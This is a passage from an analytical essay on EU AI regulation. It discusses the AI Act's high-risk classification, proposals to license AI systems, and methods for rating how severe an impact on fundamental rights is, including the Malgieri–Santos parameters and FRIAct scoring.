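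Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a listed system that they consider low-risk, such as one that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling. The provider must still register the system, and authorities can overrule its decision. The Commission wanted the Omnibus to drop the registration duty, but the deal of May 2026 requires providers to register AI systems in the EU database, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the Omnibus became law in July, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

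Standards bodies influence what the requirements for high-risk systems mean in practice, though they don't choose which systems are high-risk. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two scholars of technology law, have objected that these bodies are not equipped to settle questions of civil rights. Malgieri and Pasquale agree, but think that licensing may have to start in such institutions until better ones exist, which is a surprising concession because the value of a licence depends on the authority that grants it.

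Cabral would replace Annex III's closed list of high-risk uses with a test that each provider applies to its own system, perhaps using an adapted fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The uses now on the list would be presumed high-risk unless the provider could show otherwise. The test would cover new kinds of AI sooner. Cabral also expects it to help companies with long development cycles, which could plan for strict duties from the start. But it would give providers even more power. Cabral answers that cooperation and enforcement would make providers assess their systems honestly, which assumes that authorities have the staff to check.

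### Costs, small firms and free expression

Licensing would need even more staff. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that their standard "may not seem administrable now", and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. One possible threshold is whether a system affects more than a million people. Licence fees could help pay for the authority, much as fees from drug companies help fund the US Food and Drug Administration.

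A threshold based on size would spare many small firms, but size is a poor measure of danger. Malgieri and Pasquale recognise this, citing a start-up that sells software for scoring students. They therefore want lighter or gradual duties for small firms rather than a blanket exemption. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the burden that the threshold was meant to avoid. EU policy, meanwhile, is moving towards lighter requirements. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and some medium-sized companies, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, although Raposo dismisses such changes as mostly cosmetic.

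Before the GDPR, Italian law required the data protection authority's approval for processing sensitive data, and French law required authorisation for some high-risk processing. Malgieri and Pasquale cite these laws as a precedent for licensing AI, but they are also a warning. The Italian authority largely relied on general authorisations for whole categories of controllers rather than examining each case, and an understaffed AI authority might also approve systems in bulk. The GDPR also abolished a related duty to notify authorities of processing because, according to recital 89, it created burdens without always improving protection.

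Credit scoring is another of their precedents. US law forbids lenders to use race, sex or religion in credit scores, and several European countries have similar limits. These rules show that a state can restrict what companies infer about people, but not that licensing works, because they don't require a lender to get a licence for its scoring model.

In the United States, a company could also object that a licence restricts its freedom of speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to a parade permit, which balances the marchers' rights against public safety. They cite a 2021 case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which an Illinois court applied only a moderately strict test to a privacy law. The comparison works fairly well for facial recognition but less well for chatbots. A city can't refuse a permit because it dislikes the marchers' message, but an authority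 deciding whether a chatbot is manipulative would have to examine what it writes. Malgieri and Pasquale expect weaker protection for such speech in the EU, but a licence there would still have to be a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

### Better risk analysis or a return to rights?

Other critics disagree about what is wrong with the Act. Ebers supports risk-based regulation of AI but thinks the Act does it badly. He wants the Commission to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, use better evidence and assess systems more case by case. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported his research, although he states that the views are his own. His criticism doesn't always favour industry, since he also finds that the Act regulates some dangerous systems too little.

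In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), Leufer and Hidvegi, who have both worked for the digital rights organisation Access Now, see the risk-based approach itself as the problem. They contrast the Act with the GDPR, which they consider rights-based, and argue that moving away from that model weakens the protection of human rights. Ebers partly agrees. He doubts that a risk-based law can protect fundamental rights well, because such a law tends to address risk to society as a whole and can allow serious harm to a few people.

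Malgieri and Pasquale would keep the Act's checks before release and add the GDPR's principles. They also praise the GDPR for its "risk-based accountability duties", so they don't see it as a pure rights law. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that rights in both laws work in practice as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. But a company that ignores the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR breaks the law even when the risk is low, so borrowing those principles could still add something to the Act.

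The licensing proposal borrows from the GDPR, so changes to the GDPR would also affect it. When a draft of the Digital Omnibus leaked in November 2025, Malgieri told EUobserver that it contained unexpected and radical changes and would reduce the protection of personal data, according to Leiden University's *Risks of radical changes to some of the GDPR pillars* (2025). He later objected to a narrower definition of personal data, which would leave some AI systems outside the GDPR and no longer bound by its principles. The licensing proposal would avoid part of this problem, because he and Pasquale want the same principles to apply to AI even where the GDPR does not.

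## Measuring the severity of an impact on fundamental rights

An authority that licensed AI systems would have to decide how badly each one could affect people's rights. Anyone who writes a data protection or fundamental rights impact assessment has to make the same judgment. EU law requires these assessments but doesn't explain how to compare, say, a loss of privacy with a discriminatory refusal of a job. Malgieri and Santos try to fill this gap with a list of parameters for judging severity.

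### Why harm and violation are not enough

Harm is relatively easy to measure. Courts can put a price on lost wages, and doctors can grade injuries. Malgieri and Santos accept that this makes a harm-based assessment predictable, but they object that assessors will concentrate on money and health, which they can quantify, and neglect privacy, freedom of expression and effects on whole communities. Courts sometimes award money for such losses, but the amount is a poor guide to their importance. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, mention a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU.

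The EU's Court of Justice has also widened what counts as harm. Malgieri and Santos note that it sets no minimum threshold for non-material damage under the GDPR, and that in October 2024 it accepted that fear of data misuse can be damage. An assessor who measured severity by harm and followed these rulings would catch more violations than Malgieri and Santos's criticism implies. But the assessor would still miss the recruitment firm that ignored an applicant's request for her data, because the applicant lost nothing.

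A test of violation would catch that firm. According to Malgieri and Santos, this is why the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt wants to keep harm-based thinking out of fundamental rights. They agree with her about what rights are for. But an assessor with two problems and a limited budget needs to know which is worse, and can't learn that from a yes-or-no test.

Malgieri and Santos find the existing proposals for ranking severity too vague. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who write on technology regulation, recommend precaution when it is unclear whether a new practice violates a right. An assessor could compare the practice with clear violations, but someone would have to decide which violations are clear. Yeung and Bygrave also suggest considering culpability, scale and magnitude. For example, reading one private letter is less serious than reading five years of someone's diaries. Malgieri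 and Santos reject culpability because the responsible person's intentions affect the punishment but not the severity of the interference.

Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, relies on experts to judge how grave the consequences would be and how much effort reversing them would take. Malgieri and Santos find these elements useful but underdeveloped. They object that words such as "gravity" and "magnitude" are mostly synonyms for severity, so they don't help measure it.

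### From violations to interferences

Their solution is to grade interferences, which they illustrate with privacy. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with her private life. Filming her in the crowd is more serious, filming her in her living room through an open window is worse, and filming her on the toilet is among the most intense interferences possible. Nearly everyone would call the toilet case a violation, and most people would probably say the same of the living room case. Whether filming her in the crowd is a violation depends on the circumstances.

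In this vocabulary, an interference is any effect on a right, however small. It becomes a violation when it is serious enough for a court to hold that someone breached the right. An infringement is a breach of a specific legal rule that protects the right, such as an article of the GDPR.

European courts already assess how serious an interference with fundamental rights is. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on the retention of communications data, the Court of Justice referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". In *Tele2 Sverige*, it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify the retention of traffic and location data in that case. These rulings support the claim that severity comes in degrees. However, the judges weighed each interference against its public aim and did not provide a scale that a company could apply to its own product.

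To measure the severity of an impact on a fundamental right, Malgieri and Santos first have the assessor ask whether the system might infringe a rule that protects the right. This is close to Gellert's view that a risk to a right is a risk of non-compliance. The assessor then uses three groups of parameters to judge how serious the infringement would be.

### The three groups of parameters

Some of the parameters concern the legal seriousness of the infringement, which the maximum fine sometimes indicates. Under the GDPR, a company that fails to keep records of its processing risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, while one that ignores a person's request for her data risks up to twice as much. By this measure, the recruitment firm's silence was fairly serious. Malgieri and Santos also consider whether the infringement is reversible, how long it lasts, how many people it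 could affect and whether it breaks several laws.

Fines are an imperfect measure of severity because they also reflect deterrence. Counting broken rules can mislead too. For example, a company that doesn't tell people they can withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of the GDPR, all of which protect the same interest. Malgieri and Santos also cite a definition of "significant risk" that mentions the duration of effects, but it appears to come from a draft of the AI Act and is not in the final text.

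Another group covers how people perceive the infringement. The assessor looks for the views of society at large in surveys, research and the work of civil society organisations. She also consults the groups most affected, especially marginalised ones, and considers how individuals would feel. Anger or a loss of trust can count even without diagnosable psychological harm. Malgieri and Santos include perception partly because the European Court of Human Rights considers an applicant's own view as well as what is objectively at stake.

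The remaining parameters describe the consequences for people's lives: lost money and time, the number of people affected, whether they can recover, and their health, relationships and opportunities. In one of the paper's examples, an older customer repeatedly tries to correct an internet bill through an automated phone service and chatbots. He loses time and may also become confused and dependent on his family.

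### A hiring policy, rated

The assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high. Malgieri and Santos use hiring in several examples but never rate a complete case. The case below combines these examples, and both the combination and the ratings are only illustrative.

Suppose that for two years, a company with 50 employees has discriminated against women applying for certain positions. The policy affects 20% of the workforce, or about 10 people. Over the same period, the company has also used recruitment software that was trained on biased data and disproportionately rejects qualified women.

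| Parameter | Finding | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weight | EU equality law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment | High |
| Reversibility of the infringement | A later apology doesn't undo a discriminatory decision | High |
| Duration | Two years | Medium |
| Scope | About 10 people in one small company | Low |
| Perception by society | Surveys show strong disapproval | High |
| Perception by the group | Women's organisations consider it part of a wider pattern | High |
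| Perception by individuals | Some applicants would be angry, but others would never find out | Uncertain |
| Economic loss | Lost wages until the applicant finds other work | Medium |
| Reversibility of the consequences | The company can repair its software, but the job has gone to someone else | High |

The low rating for scope is questionable. Malgieri and Santos count employees, but the policy most hurts women who were never hired. Malgieri and Santos use a separate parameter, "scale", for the number of people who suffer the consequences. If 200 women applied and the software unfairly rejected half of them, the scale would be 100.

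It is also unclear how to combine the table's entries into a single judgement. Malgieri and Santos call their parameters "cumulative and additive", which suggests adding them up, but they also deny that severity is a straightforward calculation and want a person to consider the interference as a whole. One careful assessor might rate the severity in this case as high because of the discrimination, while another might rate it as medium because the company is small. This disagreement is a problem if the overall rating determines whether the company may use the software.

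### Turning severity into a score

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FRIAct, with a formula that would settle such disagreements. For each right, the assessor scores the intensity of the possible harm and the effort needed to remedy it from 1 to 10, then averages the two scores to get the severity. She multiplies the severity by the probability, also out of 10, to get an impact score. Before deployment, the probability is just her estimate of how likely a harmful error is. The impact score makes up 70% of the final score, and a questionnaire about the system's design makes up the other 30%. A system passes if it scores below 50, needs changes or monitoring from 50, and can't go ahead as planned from 75.

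Cosentini and colleagues test the method on LoanLens, a fictitious bank tool that gives loan officers a credit score and a chatbot to question. They give human dignity the maximum intensity of 10, because they consider a wrongful refusal of a loan a severe violation of it. The effort is 2 and the likelihood 1, since a human makes the final decision. The questionnaire score is 31 out of 100. The calculation is:

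- Severity: (10 + 2) / 2 = 6
- Impact: 6 × 1 = 6
- Final score: (0.3 × 31) + (0.7 × 6) = 13.5

The arithmetic is correct, and LoanLens passes easily. But it would also pass if these errors were almost certain, because a likelihood of 9, with everything else unchanged, would give a final score of 47.1. A system whose errors are rare, with a likelihood of 1 or 2, can't fail on its score because the highest it can reach is 44. Only a "blocking" answer in the questionnaire, such as no possibility of human override, would stop it.

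The choice of rights matters too. Cosentini and colleagues warn that the tool could be biased against women, foreigners and people with disabilities, but the nine rights they score don't include non-discrimination, privacy or data protection. They admit that the weights are arbitrary and call them a starting point. Their method is still better than the hiring table above in one respect, because errors in a formula are much easier to find than errors in an overall rating of "medium".

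Gasiola and colleagues explain that multiplying severity by probability gives a very severe but unlikely harm a low score, so an assessor may overlook it. Citing Malgieri and Santos, they argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor judges severity before considering probability. In the LoanLens case, the bank would have to address the severity score of 10 for dignity before it could point to the low likelihood of error.

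Malgieri and Santos leave out likelihood, arguing that severity logically comes first and that likelihood is easier to quantify and already better understood by scholars. The second reason is weak because, as Gasiola and colleagues show, a probability depends on what one counts. If recruitment software wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, the chance of an error in any single application is 0.1%, but the chance of at least one error in 5,000 applications is above 99%. A company could report whichever figure suits it, or collect so little data that it never observes an error and puts the probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking", and rating severity well would not prevent it.

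### Who decides how severe an impact is?

Outside experts could correct an organisation that underestimates the severity of its own system's effects. Malgieri and Santos consider experts essential but worry that political choices will be mistaken for science, and that calling in experts only shifts the difficulty to someone else.

People know how a system makes them feel, but they can be mistaken about what it does. Malgieri and Santos cite the Danish Institute for Human Rights' example of a user who feels safe because a platform promises to anonymise her data. If the anonymisation is faulty, her privacy suffers without her knowing. The Institute therefore recommends taking perceptions into account without treating them as decisive. Relying on perceptions can also disadvantage a minority if most people are prejudiced against it, which is a good reason to ask its members as well as the general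 public.

Malgieri and Santos concede that an assessor can judge individual perception only through proxies before launch, because no one has yet experienced the system. These proxies might include a panel of potential users, studies commissioned by a regulator, or a company's own tests of different versions of a product. A small employer is unlikely to have any of these.

In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) argue more broadly that the people most exposed to AI and data processing should have a say in how organisations use these technologies. They argue that the harm often falls on whole groups, especially those with a history of marginalisation, and that opaque systems are hard to control democratically. One of their examples is aerial surveillance in Baltimore, where a US appeals court considered the effect on mostly Black neighbourhoods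 as well as on individuals.

But Kaminski and Malgieri also recognise that consultation can become a formality. Many laws only encourage it or leave the details vague. Article 35(9) of the GDPR, for example, requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives only "where appropriate". A company can also use consultation to manage the risks of a system that a community would prefer to refuse. They recommend firmer legal duties and better access to information and expertise. They call participation "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability, and would add a group right to contest AI systems already in use. In the hiring case, a women's organisation could then challenge the software on behalf of applicants who never learned why the company rejected them.

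Malgieri had pressed for participation while the AI Act was still being negotiated. Tafani writes in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* that he launched an academic appeal in 2023 with Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani of the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre that Malgieri co-directed. The Italian version in Agenda Digitale (2023) is dated 12 September and lists Malgieri first among the signatories, who also included Hildebrandt. ANSA (2023) reported that more than 150 professors had signed by 27 September.

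The signatories feared that negotiators would weaken the European Parliament's proposal for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covered high-risk AI in the public and private sectors. They asked for clear parameters, public summaries of the results, participation by affected people and a role for independent public authorities. They also wanted the FRIA to fit into the Act's wider risk-based approach.

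The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act is weaker than its advocates wanted. Article 27 leaves out many private companies and sets no parameters for measuring severity. Deployers must notify an authority of the results, but only public bodies have to register a summary. Under Recital 96, deployers "could involve" affected groups, but they have no duty to do so. The 2025 paper by Malgieri and Santos can be read as an attempt to supply the missing parameters.

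### Effects that break no specific rule

Because the method begins with an infringement, it is hard to apply to its own first example, staring at someone in a crowd. Staring generally breaks no specific rule, so there is no infringement to rate, although Malgieri and Santos call it an interference. This problem matters more for new technology, which can affect people in ways that legislators haven't considered. For example, recruitment software might reject people who apply from cheap phones. EU equality directives don't treat poverty as a protected characteristic, so an assessor who looked only at those directives might find nothing to measure.

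Malgieri and Santos partly anticipate this gap. They suggest relying on society's perception where no legislation identifies a violation, and they count rules from case law as well as statutes. The GDPR's broad principles also narrow it, since rejecting applicants for owning a cheap phone may well be unfair processing. The gap is therefore larger for effects that don't involve personal data.

The AI Act's wording may also limit the method. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that the crucial provision of Article 27 focuses on potential harm, and concludes that deployers assess the impact on rights only indirectly. Malgieri and Santos emphasise the broader phrase "impact on fundamental rights" in the same article. If the narrower reading prevails, a deployer could complete its FRIA by listing harms and ignore most of Malgieri and Santos's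 parameters.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), a later project in which Malgieri took part, adapts the three groups of parameters for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires these companies to assess negative effects on fundamental rights and have independent auditors check their work. The toolkit divides a platform into parts, such as its recommendation system and its content moderation, and the assessor considers who might be in a vulnerable position in relation to each. The assessor then decides whether there is an interference with a right and applies a proportionality test to decide whether it is justified. An unjustified interference is enough, so the assessor doesn't have to find a breach of a more specific rule first.

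This makes the method better suited to new harms, but its terms have become less consistent. Sekwenz and colleagues use "infringement" to mean a violation of a right, whereas Malgieri and Santos had distinguished the two. Sekwenz and colleagues tested the design in three workshops, with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two scenarios about platform users. Such workshops can improve a toolkit, but they can't show how a platform would use it when answering honestly might mean having to change a profitable product.

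The proportionality test also gives companies a job that courts usually do. Malgieri and Santos acknowledge that scholars disagree about this. Gellert thinks that companies processing personal data can balance rights against other interests, but Bart van der Sloot, another data protection scholar, objects. Independent audits may make this balancing more credible on large platforms, but Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't require an independent audit of a deployer's FRIA.
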